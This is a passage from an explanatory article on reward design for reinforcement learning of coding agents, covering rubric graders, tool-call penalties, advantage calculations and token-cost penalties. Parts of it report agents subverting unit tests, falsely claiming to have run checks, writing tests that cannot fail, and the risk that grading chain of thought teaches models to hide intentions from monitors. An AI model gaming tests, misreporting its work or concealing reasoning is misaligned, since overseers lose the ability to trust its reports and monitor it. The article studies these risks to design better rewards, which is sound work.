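The rubric did best, though a judge model with no rubric came within 4 points. When the rubric writer couldn't explore the repository, results fell by 4.0 points for the first model and 1.4 for the second. The 1.4-point drop may well be noise, since the reported margin for scores on that model's patches is about 2.2 points either way.

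The rubric scores also agreed well with the official tests, with an AUC of 0.886. However, if the comparison mixes patches from different tasks, a grader can get a high AUC partly by recognising easy tasks. For training, it matters more whether the grader can rank attempts at the same task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at the software company Faros AI, 2026) measured this for an adapted version of the method, on 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems. The rubrics could tell good attempts from bad ones within a task, with a passing patch outscoring a failing one 82.6% of the time on average.

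Gerek and colleagues also found that the rubric scores separate passing from failing patches less clearly for stronger systems. The average gap between the two was 0.48 for the weakest system and 0.06 for the strongest, whose failed patches met most of the criteria. If the same happens as an agent improves during training, a reward based on the rubric alone would gradually stop distinguishing success from failure, so developers would still need tests.

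Scale AI's results all concern choosing among finished patches, not training an agent. SWE-RM's two early versions show that a grader that is good at choosing patches isn't necessarily good for training. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training to future work, and expect it to be difficult because of reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure) and because the agent keeps changing.

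Other teams have trained agents with rubrics, but mostly to grade something besides the patch. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.7% on SWE-bench Verified for an agent trained with a rubric-based reward, but its rubric scores how well the agent verifies its work. The rubric in *SWE-TRACE* does include constraints on the edit, such as which function to change or which behaviour to preserve, but it also covers working habits and the number of steps. Xiaomi uses solution rubrics for MiMo-V2.6 to rank patches that already pass the tests, which is closer to the problem of separating A from B.

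### A rubric for the example

We need a specific bug to write a rubric for the example. Suppose a program crashes when a user leaves a time limit blank in its settings file, and according to the issue, the program should use the default limit instead. Patch A adds a check to the function that reads time limits. Patch B rewrites the code that reads all the settings, adds its own function for trimming spaces, and accidentally treats a limit of 0 as blank. None of the tests covers a limit of 0.

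An agent that explored the repository could find that a trimming function called `clean_value` already exists, and that the program reports every invalid setting with an error called `ConfigError`. It might then write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirement:** a blank time limit gives the default | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Edge case:** a limit of 0 stays 0 | 3 | Yes | No |
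| **Edge case:** a value made only of spaces counts as blank | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| **Scope:** the code that reads other settings is unchanged | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Minimality:** the patch uses `clean_value` and adds no second trimming function | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Convention:** invalid limits raise `ConfigError` | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Test:** the patch adds a test for a blank limit | 1 | No | Yes |

Patch A meets criteria worth 13 of the 14 points and scores 0.93, while patch B meets criteria worth 6 and scores 0.43. B's mistake with 0 is an ordinary bug, so the developer should add a test for it once the rubric has exposed it. Tests of behaviour would not catch a second trimming function, because the program behaves the same with or without it.

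The minimality criterion specifies an unnecessary addition and doesn't limit the number of lines. A strict limit would favour patches that hide a symptom over those that fix its cause, since fixing the cause can take more code. Raghavendra and colleagues describe a patch to the plotting library Matplotlib that hid a symptom. Saving a figure with a small inset plot crashed the program, and the patch avoided the crash by giving the inset a size of zero. The patch passed all the tests, but the inset no longer appeared in the right place in the saved figure. It therefore failed the rubric's criterion that the inset must keep its position and size.

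### Which criteria can a judge check?

The easiest criteria to check concern facts visible in the patch, such as whether it deletes a test, adds a dependency or edits a certain file. A simple script could check many of these. They are weak evidence of whether the bug is fixed, since a tidy patch can still be wrong. In the Faros AI study, the integrity criteria alone ranked a passing patch above a failing one only 58% of the time, compared with about 76% to 77% for each of the other three groups of criteria. They are therefore a poor substitute for tests, but they can still be useful for grading quality, where the aim is to measure what the tests leave out.

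Criteria about behaviour are harder to judge. To decide whether a limit of 0 stays 0, the judge has to trace the code without running it, and sometimes the answer depends on code outside the patch. If a patch changes how a function is called, for example, the judge may miss old calls elsewhere in the repository. Gerek and colleagues found that patches that passed the target tests but broke an existing test still scored 0.68 on average, not far below the 0.84 for patches that passed everything. If a developer can run the code, a test grades these criteria better.

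Grading a patch on codebase conventions is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of taste. A rubric item such as "follows the project's style" makes the judge guess the style, especially since it can't see the repository. "Raises `ConfigError`" is easy to check, but only because the rubric writer has already looked up the convention. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) includes instructions that bar rubric writers from using vague terms such as "best practice" and "thoroughness" unless the rubric defines the concrete evidence to look for. Defining the evidence makes the marking more consistent, but someone still has to decide whether the convention matters and how much weight to give it.

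Most of the variation seems to come from that choice of criteria rather than from the marking. When Gerek and colleagues had the judge mark the same patches five times against the same rubrics, scores typically varied by about 0.02. When they generated new rubrics for the same tasks, the variation was about four times as large. A patch's reward could therefore depend noticeably on which rubric the agent happened to write. Every rollout in a group should at least be scored against the same rubric.

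Rubric writers can also mistake one solution for the only one. The Matplotlib rubric required the patch to set a particular attribute before a particular function call, so a sound fix that worked another way would lose points. In the Faros AI study, the programmers' own patches scored 0.81 on average, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. Their lowest marks were for file change, where a criterion can prescribe a location that the issue doesn't require. In comparisons with failing patches, the rubrics correctly identified the passing patch 87% of the time when it resembled the reference and 76% of the time when it didn't. Rubrics may therefore retain some of the bias that made text similarity a poor reward, even though the agent that writes them never sees the reference.

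Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. A judge model classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, mostly because they pointed to a missed cause or edge case. It classed the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because they required one particular solution or repeated another criterion. These percentages depend on the model's judgement and come from a sample of 100 problems.

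The same classification counts purely stylistic objections as unhelpful, which makes sense when the aim is to find correct patches. A company that wants its agent to write readable code may also care about names, comments and how the code is divided into functions. A judge can apply a stated style preference fairly consistently, but experienced programmers disagree about many of these preferences, and the judge's consistency doesn't show which of them are right. If the company rewards one style, the agent will learn to use it in every repository, including those whose maintainers prefer another.

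## How are tool calls and working habits graded?

A finished patch doesn't show how the agent produced it. In the example, A and C both submit small patches that pass every test, but C makes two malformed tool calls and claims to have run a check that it didn't. A short program can find the malformed calls in the log, but a model judge or a person has to decide whether an agent checked its fix properly, because there are many reasonable ways to check one.

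### Rules for tool calls

KwaiKAT's rules deduct reward for seven kinds of fault:

| Fault | What the rule is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| A call fails because a parameter is missing or wrong | Failed commands and wasted turns |
| The model writes a call inside its reasoning | Calls that the harness can't parse or run |
| The model calls the same tool repeatedly in one turn | Redundant work |
| The model makes more parallel calls than a set limit | Heavy loads that can destabilise training |
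| The reasoning and the reply repeat the same text | Wordy output |
| The text contains garbled or illegal characters | Errors in software that later reads the output |
| The agent leaves temporary scripts, logs or caches behind | Clutter that can interfere with later commands or tests |

Rules like these take almost no compute and give consistent results, but they can penalise sensible work. An agent that needs five files can save four turns by calling the same tool five times in one turn. KwaiKAT allows reasonable batches under its limit on parallel calls, but doesn't explain whether its rule on repeated calls ignores calls with different arguments. If that rule counts them as repeats, it penalises batches that the limit allows.

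A failed call doesn't always mean the agent was careless either. One of the team's examples of a bad call is an edit that failed because the text to be replaced wasn't in the file. The agent may have misremembered the file, or a formatting command may have just changed it, and the error message would be the same in both cases.

KwaiKAT credits its reward system with raising pass rates, saving tokens and making behaviour more uniform. KwaiKAT doesn't report the size of the penalties or results from training without them, so we can't tell how much the penalties contributed.

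Whether a tool call is valid also depends on the harness, and an agent trained in only one harness may learn its conventions instead of learning to use tools in general. KwaiKAT found that parsing failures rose significantly when it switched such an agent to a different tool format. It therefore trains in several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and varies the names, arguments and output formats of the tools in its training data.

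Xiaomi uses a set of small harnesses that it can vary one part at a time. While MiMo-V2.6 trained in four of these, its average score on the DeepSWE benchmark rose from about 50% to 66% in three harnesses it had never trained in. Some of that gain must come from better programming, but the improvement wasn't tied to the training harnesses.

### Ending the rollout at the first invalid turn

When a model makes a malformed tool call, many harnesses return a hint about the correct syntax. If the agent then fixes the bug, a test-only reward reinforces the malformed call along with the rest of the rollout. Liu and colleagues at Snowflake prevent this by ending the rollout at the first invalid format or duplicate tool call and giving it a reward of zero. A rollout also gets zero if it runs out of turns or tokens, or if the agent doesn't explicitly submit its work.

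To test this rule, the team checked whether a small model could learn a fixed set of tasks and keep solving them. They chose 160 tasks that the model had solved at least once in four attempts, then trained on them repeatedly, with five rollouts per task in each pass. Two public training recipes reached a pass rate of about 70% before becoming unstable. One fell to 36% within two updates and then recovered, while the other, an asynchronous recipe called Prime-RL, collapsed. Liu and colleagues started from Prime-RL and added their changes in stages:

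| Training set-up | Pass rate on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| Prime-RL recipe | About 70%, then collapse by pass 11 |
| Zero reward for invalid turns, checking parsed calls | 74.5%, then collapse from pass 42 |
| The same, also checking raw tokens | About 80%, with a peak of 87.3% and no collapse |
| The same, with fixes to the training system | 93.0% over passes 100–150 and 95.8% over passes 200–230 |

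The difference between parsed calls and raw tokens explains the collapse at pass 42. The model produces a stream of tokens, and a parser converts part of it into a structured tool call. Parsers tolerate some errors, so a call may still run with a missing tag. A check that examines only the parser's output then passes the repaired call, and training reinforces the faulty text the model wrote. Liu and colleagues ran 13 deliberately malformed turns through the training software of four public frameworks, and most still produced a working call. Their own check on parsed calls missed 6 of the 13. The stricter check also examines the raw text of the reasoning block, the markers around each call and the tags inside it.

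The fixes to the training system dealt with other problems, such as rounding differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model. Training still collapsed with these fixes but without the raw-token check, which is good evidence that the check matters. The curves vary, though, and one rerun labelled as using the check stayed below 60%.

Measuring success on training tasks would normally be a poor test, since it shows nothing about new ones. Here the aim was to find out whether the model forgets what it has learned. Suppose that in each pass it learns a share g of the tasks it can't yet solve and forgets a share d of those it can. Its progress stops when gains and losses are equal:

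**share of tasks mastered = g ÷ (g + d)**

If the model learns 9% of the unsolved tasks in each pass and forgets 1% of the solved ones, it can never master more than 90% of the tasks. The full recipe later raised the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%, but we can't tell how much of that gain came from the rule on invalid turns.

Ending a rollout at the first invalid tool call suits a model that already writes valid calls nearly all the time. If 1% of turns contain an invalid call and the errors are independent, only about 61% of rollouts get through 50 turns without one. The other 39% get no reward, and the agent gets no practice in recovering from invalid calls. That practice is useful because users' harnesses will probably still return hints after an invalid call.

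### Where the penalty lands

In the example, ending the rollout at the first malformed call would stop C before it submitted its correct patch. The rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, so C would get the same advantage as D, −0.5. Training would discourage everything C had done up to that point, including any sound searching.

A small deduction has the opposite problem. Suppose a rule takes 0.1 off the reward for each malformed call. C's two malformed calls lower its reward to 0.8, and the group's mean becomes 0.7, so the advantages are 0.3 for A and B, 0.1 for C and −0.7 for D. C's advantage is still positive and applies to every token in C, so training makes the malformed calls slightly more likely.

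To avoid this, the software has to give the faulty turn a different advantage from the rest of the rollout. KwaiKAT does this with PPO's critic, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The software calculates the advantage from the errors in those predictions:

- **prediction error at token t:** δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ
- **advantage at token t:** δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is any reward or penalty given at that token, V is the critic's prediction, and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1. If the software puts a penalty of 0.1 on the last token of a malformed call, that token's advantage falls by 0.1. Earlier tokens lose less the further back they are. If γλ is 0.99, a token 50 places earlier loses about 0.06. Tokens after the call lose nothing, as long as the critic's predictions stay the same.

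Xiaomi gets a similar effect without a critic. Software first flags the tokens in turns with faults such as broken markup, a tool name that doesn't exist or malformed arguments. It then adjusts the rollout's advantage, a, token by token:

- **In a rollout with a positive advantage:** flagged tokens get 0, and the others get α × a.
- **In a rollout with a negative advantage:** flagged tokens get κ × a, where κ is greater than 1, and the others get β × a.

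So a malformed call earns nothing in a good rollout and gets extra punishment in a bad one. The factors α and β keep the totals the same. Let F₊ be the sum of the original advantages over all the flagged tokens in good rollouts, and U₊ the same sum over the unflagged tokens. The flagged tokens now receive nothing, so the others must receive the whole of F₊ + U₊:

**α × U₊ = F₊ + U₊, so α = 1 + F₊ ÷ U₊**

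In bad rollouts, let F₋ and U₋ be the corresponding sums with the minus signs removed. The flagged tokens now take κ × F₋ of the punishment, so the others must take less:

**κ × F₋ + β × U₋ = F₋ + U₋, so β = 1 − (κ − 1) × F₋ ÷ U₋**

The sums cover the whole training batch, so credit removed from a malformed call in one rollout can go to clean turns in another. Xiaomi sets a maximum for α and a minimum for β, and the totals no longer balance exactly when either reaches its limit.

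To apply this to the example, suppose the four rollouts are the whole batch and the model wrote all the tokens counted there, 210,000 across A, B and C. C's two malformed calls take up 400 of them. Suppose also that D wrote 50,000 tokens, including one malformed call of 200, and that κ is 2. With test-only rewards, the advantages become:

| Tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| C's malformed calls | 0.25 | 0 |
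| Everything else in A, B and C | 0.25 | 0.2505 |
| D's malformed call | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Everything else in D | −0.75 | −0.747 |

When errors are this rare, the rebalancing changes little. It matters more for a model that makes many errors. If a fifth of the tokens in bad rollouts were flagged, β would fall to 0.75. Xiaomi rebalances because too much punishment can make the model's choices increasingly random, which can destabilise training.

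The rule stops rewarding C's malformed calls but doesn't punish them. Such calls are punished only in rollouts that scored below their group's average, so a fault that appeared only in successful rollouts would go unpunished however often it occurred. The same software can also end a rollout as soon as it detects a fault, much as Snowflake's does, but it can treat the faulty turn differently from the turns before it. It can exclude text from the update when the infrastructure caused a failure.

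### Showing the agent a better action

A penalty makes a bad call less likely but doesn't show the agent what to do instead. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that does both at a single turn. In the company's example, the agent calls an unavailable tool, receives the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the one error barely affects the final reward.

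The software goes back to the turn with the error and inserts a short hint into the context, in this case a reminder that lists the available tools. It then calculates the model's probability for each possible next token with the hint included. These probabilities serve as the teacher, and the student is the same model without the hint. An extra training loss moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole rollout.

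Suppose the model, without the hint, gives a 60% chance to a tool called `find_text`, which doesn't exist, and 30% to `grep`, which does. When the hint lists the available tools, those chances become 2% and 90%. Training then makes the model more likely to choose `grep` even without the hint. This is more informative than a penalty, which would reduce the 60% without specifying which tool should become more likely.

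The method works only if the model acts better with the hint than without it. Reminding a model of a tool's name will usually help, but telling it that it's looking in the wrong part of the repository may not, if it can't work out where to look instead. A person or program also has to find the faulty turn and write a suitable hint, and Cursor doesn't describe how it does either. Cursor used the method for many kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication, and considers the new model more pleasant to work with, but it gives no comparison with a model trained without hints.

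### Habits that need judgement

A rule can detect whether the agent ran a test command, but not whether the test was relevant to the bug. For questions like this, KwaiKAT uses a model judge with a rubric. To write the rubric, the team read real rollouts and wrote a criterion for each recurring mistake that clearly harmed the work. Each criterion specifies what triggers it, when it applies and how it affects the reward.

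The published examples include faults such as these:

- The agent changes the code without first reproducing the bug, running a test or debugging.
- It doesn't run the repository's own tests for the reported problem after the fix.
- It tests the reported case but nothing else that the change might have broken.
- It tries broader tests, but the command fails and so provides no evidence.
- It keeps running tests with the wrong command or from the wrong directory.

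Several criteria have exceptions for agents that work well in a different way. An agent may skip reproducing the bug if it correctly identifies the cause by reading the code, the existing tests or the project's history. Not running existing tests counts as a fault only if there are relevant ones. Without these exceptions, the judge would reward a fixed routine, and the agent would waste time on steps the task doesn't need.

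The rubric favours changing strategy when something isn't working. To recognise when a change is due, the judge has to read the outputs and edits between commands. In a list of commands alone, rerunning a test after an edit, which is good practice, can look like running the same broken command five times.

KwaiKAT found that an ordinary language model didn't follow the rubric strictly enough, so it trained a specialised judge with reinforcement learning. People marked which criteria a set of old rollouts had violated and explained why, and the team kept only the labels that the log fully supported. The judge then read each rollout and listed the violations it found. Its own reward was:

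- **if the rollout has violations:** (true violations found ÷ all true violations) − λ × false alarms
- **if it has none:** 1 − λ × false alarms

This penalty λ is unrelated to the λ in PPO. Suppose a rollout has three true violations, and the judge finds two of them and reports one that isn't there. If λ is 0.3, the judge's reward is 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37. Finding all three with no false alarms would earn 1, and reporting nothing would earn 0.

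The formula also determines how sure the judge should be before it reports a fault. With three true violations, a correct report adds 1/3 and a false alarm subtracts 0.3, so reporting raises the judge's expected score if it is more than about 47% sure. With only one true violation, a correct report adds 1, and the threshold drops to about 23%. A low λ would therefore encourage the judge to report doubtful faults, and the coding agent would lose reward for faults it hadn't committed. If λ were high, the judge would be encouraged to miss real faults.

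According to KwaiKAT, training made the judge better at using the whole rollout and less likely to be misled by keywords, such as a mention of tests when the agent had run no relevant ones. KwaiKAT doesn't report how often the trained judge agrees with people, or what happens to the coding agent without the judge. In the example, a judge like this should notice if C failed to run the relevant tests, but none of the published criteria covers false claims in the closing report.

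Xiaomi's behaviour rubrics are specific to each task. For some tasks that its model usually solves, an agent compares several earlier attempts and writes criteria for good work, such as which evidence to gather and which effects of the change to check. A habit seen in one successful attempt doesn't automatically become a requirement. During training, a grader agent scores the rollout from inside its sandbox, and the software multiplies the test reward by this score, so a rollout with good habits still gets no reward if its patch fails the tests.

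*Before the Rollout Ends* offers some evidence on how well good habits predict a working patch. Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter agent on unfinished rollouts. They stopped each rollout after a fixed number of turns and scored it against a rubric that covered habits such as locating the relevant code, checking for regressions after an edit and abandoning an unproductive approach. No tests ran during this training. The agent solved 51.6% of held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete rollouts with tests, and its training used about half as many tokens.

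That is a small lead, and the rubrics still depended on tests. A stronger model wrote them by comparing earlier attempts that passed with ones that failed, and the team kept a rubric only if it ranked those attempts more accurately. Even so, when the team compared pairs of rollouts during training, the rubric and the tests agreed on which was better only about 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so working carefully made success more likely but far from certain.

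The weights also mattered. The stronger model often gave too much weight to secondary habits and too little to the mistake that usually decided the task. When the team adjusted the weights to match the test results, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66% to 73%. A developer who writes a sensible list of good habits but guesses the weights could easily misjudge them in the same way.

An agent can learn to perform any rewarded habit without serving its purpose. For example, it could satisfy a criterion about testing by writing a test that can't fail, or by running a large test suite that never runs the changed code. The judge needs a record of what each test ran and what it returned, and even then it may give credit wrongly.

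### Should a grader read the agent's reasoning?

Most current agents write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can be valuable evidence about behaviour. In one of Xiaomi's examples, an agent that had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a newer version of it. This could have been an innocent way to compare versions, but the reasoning showed that the agent was looking for "a more recent fix", and it then inspected the newer source code.

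In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, a monitor (a separate system that looks for misbehaviour) read a coding agent's reasoning along with its actions and outputs. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the unit tests. During training, the agent found two ways to subvert the tests that worked in nearly all its environments.

If the reward uses this evidence to penalise any rollout whose reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, the agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing the plan down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning may contain information that the model is rewarded for keeping out of its final output, such as an intention to misbehave. Grading the reasoning too gives the model the same incentive to keep such information out of its reasoning.

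For this reason, OpenAI aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has done so by accident while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on reasoning would make it less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood Research also reports similar accidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

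KwaiKAT applies some of its rules to the reasoning because a tool call written there may never run, garbled characters can break software that later processes the text, and repeating the reasoning in the reply wastes tokens. These rules concern the form of the text, so an agent gains nothing under them by hiding a plan. Snowflake's check on the format of the reasoning block is similar. Such rules seem much less risky than asking a judge whether the agent's intentions were good. The rule against repetition is the most questionable, since an agent could satisfy it by writing less reasoning, which would leave less for a monitor to read.

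KwaiKAT comes closer to grading the content when it selects rollouts as training data. It scores the reasoning before an edit, among other things, and the scores can also be used to train reward models. A rollout with a plausible explanation could then be more likely to become a training example, even if the explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision.

A judge can grade most of the habits in KwaiKAT's rubric without seeing the agent's reasoning, because the log records whether the agent reproduced the bug, which tests it ran and what they returned. The exception for finding a cause by reading the code is harder to apply, because the judge may have to infer from the files opened and the final edit whether the agent understood the bug. Developers could instead ask the agent to explain the cause in its visible report and grade that explanation.

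When graders can't see the model's reasoning, they can't give a higher score to reasoning that merely looks better. Training can still change how the model reasons, because the reasoning tokens normally receive the rollout's advantage like any others. This indirect effect seems small so far. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale of current leading models didn't appear to make their behaviour meaningfully harder to monitor.

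## How are length and cost penalised without teaching the agent to do too little?

Rollouts A and C from the example both fix the bug with a small patch, but A uses 40,000 tokens and C uses 100,000. The user pays for those tokens and waits for them. A reward based only on tests reinforces both rollouts equally, and over many updates this can make an agent slower and more expensive. Deducting some reward for every token counters this, but it can also teach an agent to skip useful work or give up on hard tasks.

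### Why rollouts grow

Extra work often helps a little. Suppose rereading the relevant files before submitting raises an agent's pass rate from 70% to 71% and uses 20,000 tokens. If the reward depends only on tests, training favours the rereading because the reward doesn't penalise the extra tokens.

Some extra work is well worth doing. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports results for runs of up to several hours on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security exploits. The share of problems solved rose by roughly the same amount each time the working time doubled. So the aim is to remove work that adds little without making every rollout short.

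The way the training software averages its update can also make rollouts longer. GRPO originally divided by response length, which lengthens rollouts because it discourages long failures less than short ones. Cursor removed this division. Xiaomi averages the update within each task before combining tasks, so a task with very long rollouts doesn't dominate the batch. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, this keeps responses from growing too quickly.

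Long rollouts are expensive for developers too. Producing rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models. In a run without Xiaomi's online grader, rollouts grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, which made it hard to keep improving the pass rate.

### How a flat penalty can backfire

A flat penalty deducts the same amount for every token, whatever the task. Suppose the software deducts 0.05 for every 10,000 tokens, and D again wrote 50,000. The rewards for A, B, C and D become 0.8, 0.65, 0.5 and −0.25, and the advantages are 0.375, 0.225, 0.075 and −0.675. This ranking is sensible because the shortest success comes first and the failure comes last.

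The trouble comes with tasks the agent rarely solves. Suppose four rollouts of a harder task all fail:

| Failed rollout | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up almost at once | 5,000 | −0.025 | 0.37 |
| Finds the right file | 60,000 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| Fixes part of the bug | 100,000 | −0.50 | −0.11 |
| Comes close to a full fix | 150,000 | −0.75 | −0.36 |

The rollout that gave up gets almost the same advantage as A got for fixing a bug with few tokens. Occasional successes may not offset this. If a serious attempt takes 150,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, its average reward is 0.5 − 0.75, or −0.25, while giving up at once earns about 0.

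An agent can also learn to skip investigation on tasks it usually solves. Suppose 30,000 tokens of reading and testing raise the success rate from 80% to 90%. The higher success rate adds 0.10 to the average reward, but the token penalty subtracts 0.15, so training favours skipping the work. The agent may still write in its closing message that it tested the fix, since the claim takes only a few tokens.

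A smaller penalty reduces both problems but is less effective at preventing waste. If the software divides advantages by the standard deviation, a smaller penalty doesn't help in groups where every rollout fails, because the division magnifies small differences. Developers can avoid this by dropping the division or, as Xiaomi does, by filtering out those groups.

Another option is a fixed limit. In a 2025 OpenAI talk at an AI Engineer conference, a speaker described penalising any rollout that exceeds a budget, which was ten tool calls in his example. Models learned to stay within it while doing their tasks at least as well as before. Liu and colleagues at Snowflake give zero reward to a rollout that uses up its budget. A limit is simple and doesn't reward giving up, because an early failure earns no more than a late one. However, it gives the agent no reason to use less than the limit allows,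 and one limit rarely suits every task. Ten calls may be plenty for looking up a customer's order but far too few for fixing a bug that spans several files.

### A price for each effort level

Many coding products have an effort setting, which controls how much work the agent puts into a task. In a lesson on Claude's version, Anthropic explains that users can spend more on tasks they consider worth it and less on others. It also says that a leading model at lower effort often does better than an older model at maximum effort. For such a setting to be useful, developers have to train the model to work well with both small and large budgets.

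Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company trained all the effort levels of one model in a single run, with this reward:

**R = S − λC**

S is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λ is the weight on cost, which depends on the effort level. Cognition chose this form partly to reflect users' actual costs as directly as possible. SWE-2's base model, Kimi K3, was trained with a more complicated process. Its developers trained a separate expert for each combination of subject area and effort level, then combined the experts into one model.

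If we measure C in dollars, the average reward is the success rate minus λ times the average cost. Spending more raises it only if:

**increase in success rate ÷ increase in cost > λ**

Suppose λ is 0.05. Going from $1 to $2 pays if the success rate rises from 60% to 68%, because a gain of 0.08 exceeds the extra charge of 0.05. Going on to $3 doesn't pay if it brings the success rate only to 71%. With other values of λ, a different budget gives the highest average reward:

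| λ | $1, 60% success | $2, 68% success | $3, 71% success | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41 | $1 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | $2 |
| 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 | $3 |

A high λ therefore suits a low effort level. Cognition matches each λ to the slope of the base model's Pareto frontier at the relevant effort level. The frontier shows the best success rate available at each cost, so its slope is the extra success the model was already getting for each extra dollar.

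The table shows why this is sensible. Suppose medium effort initially costs $2 a task. With λ at 0.05, the agent loses reward if it spends less and fails more often, or if it spends more for a small gain. To earn a higher reward, it has to solve more tasks for the same money or the same tasks for less. If λ were 0.10, it could raise its reward from 0.48 to 0.50 just by doing less.

We can also estimate how strongly λ affects the length of a run. Suppose the success rate rises by b each time the cost doubles, much as SWE-2.1's results on ExploitGym rose with time. The slope of the curve at cost C is then about b ÷ 0.69C, and further spending stops paying when the slope falls to λ:

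**best cost = b ÷ (0.69 × λ)**

If b is 0.10, the best cost is about $2.90 when λ is 0.05 and $5.80 when λ is 0.025. On a curve like this, halving λ doubles the best cost.

SWE-2's reward also penalises the cost of failed rollouts. With λ at 0.05, a failed rollout that costs $2 gets a reward of −0.10. This is fair to users, who usually pay for failed runs too, and those runs can make up much of the bill. *SWE-Effi* (2025) found that in one system built on the SWE-Agent harness, an unresolved attempt used over four times as many resources as a successful one. If an agent with that ratio solved 60% of its tasks, failures would account for about 73% of its spending, and a penalty applied only to successes would not cover that share.

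But penalising the cost of failed attempts brings back the incentive to give up. An attempt that costs C is worth making only if its chance of success is above λC. At λ = 0.05, that threshold is 10% for a $2 attempt, which seems reasonable. For a $10 attempt it is 50%, and a task that costs more than $20 can't earn a positive reward even if the agent is certain to solve it. A long migration or a difficult security problem could easily cost that much. Matching λ to the base model's curve prevents the worst mismatches, but the curve is an average over many tasks, so λ can still be too high for the hardest ones.

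### Charging only successful rollouts

For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi deducts reward for length only from rollouts that pass, and only when more than a set share of the group passes. It compares each passing rollout with other passing rollouts of the same task, so a rollout isn't penalised just because its task needs 150,000 tokens.

The software first picks a reference length, ℓ*, which is a set percentile of the lengths of the passing rollouts. For a passing rollout of length ℓ, the deduction is:

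**X × [clip((ℓ ÷ ℓ* − 1 − δ) ÷ (s − δ), 0, 1)]^γ**

The expression ℓ ÷ ℓ* − 1 is the rollout's excess over the reference, so a rollout twice as long has an excess of 1. The other symbols are settings:

- **X** is the largest possible deduction.
- **δ** is the excess that the rule tolerates for free.
- **s** is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum.
- **γ** sets how gently the deduction begins.

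The clip function turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1.

Xiaomi doesn't give the values it used, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the reference is 40,000 tokens, δ is 0.25, s is 1.25, X is 0.2 and γ is 1. B's excess is 70,000 ÷ 40,000 − 1, or 0.75. Subtracting the tolerance leaves 0.5, and the deduction is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. C's excess of 1.5 is above the maximum, so it loses the full 0.2.

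| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Passes the tests? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deduction | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.125 | −0.675 |

With these settings, a passing rollout always earns at least 0.8, so even a very long one scores higher than a failure. Every failure earns 0, so the agent gains nothing by failing quickly. The deduction applies only to tasks where the agent's pass rate reaches the minimum, so training doesn't discourage long searches that succeed on tasks the agent rarely solves.

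C's advantage is positive, so training still reinforces its long route, but less than A's. The penalty has more effect in a group where every rollout passes, provided the developer keeps such groups. If the group contained only A, B and C, the mean would be 0.9 and C's advantage would be −0.1.

The deductions also lower the group's mean from 0.75 to 0.675, which makes the advantage of D, the failed rollout, less negative even though D is no better than before. Developers can prevent this by calculating the length adjustment only among the passing rollouts. In the example, that would add 0.1 to A's original advantage, subtract 0.1 from C's and leave B and D unchanged.

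The penalty also depends on which percentile sets the reference. If the reference were the median of the passing rollouts, 70,000 tokens, only C would lose reward, about 0.04. A low percentile puts more pressure on the agent to use fewer tokens, but in the shortest passing rollout the agent may have guessed the cause correctly or skipped a regression check that the task's tests happened not to need. Comparing every other rollout with that one would penalise careful work. The tolerance also stops the standard from tightening forever, because no passing rollout loses reward once they are all within 25% of the reference.

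*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) tests a similar idea by penalising a long rollout only if the model already solves the problem and has produced a shorter rollout. Responses became 20% to 40% shorter, with comparable or higher accuracy. A model trained this way on mathematics also wrote shorter answers to coding problems, and the paper reports that training without tools shortened an agent's work on SWE-bench Verified. This is decent evidence that penalising length only after the model has mastered a task can remove waste without much harm, though most of the evidence comes from single answers rather than long agent runs.

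The disadvantage is that Xiaomi's length penalty alone gives an agent no direct reason to stop after 200,000 fruitless tokens. Training on the tasks it solves might teach it to use fewer tokens in general, but if its failures cost several times as much as its successes, the user could still pay mostly for failed runs.

### A penalty that levels off

Cursor wanted Composer 2 to be quick on easy requests and to think longer on hard ones. It used a penalty that rises steeply at first and then levels off:

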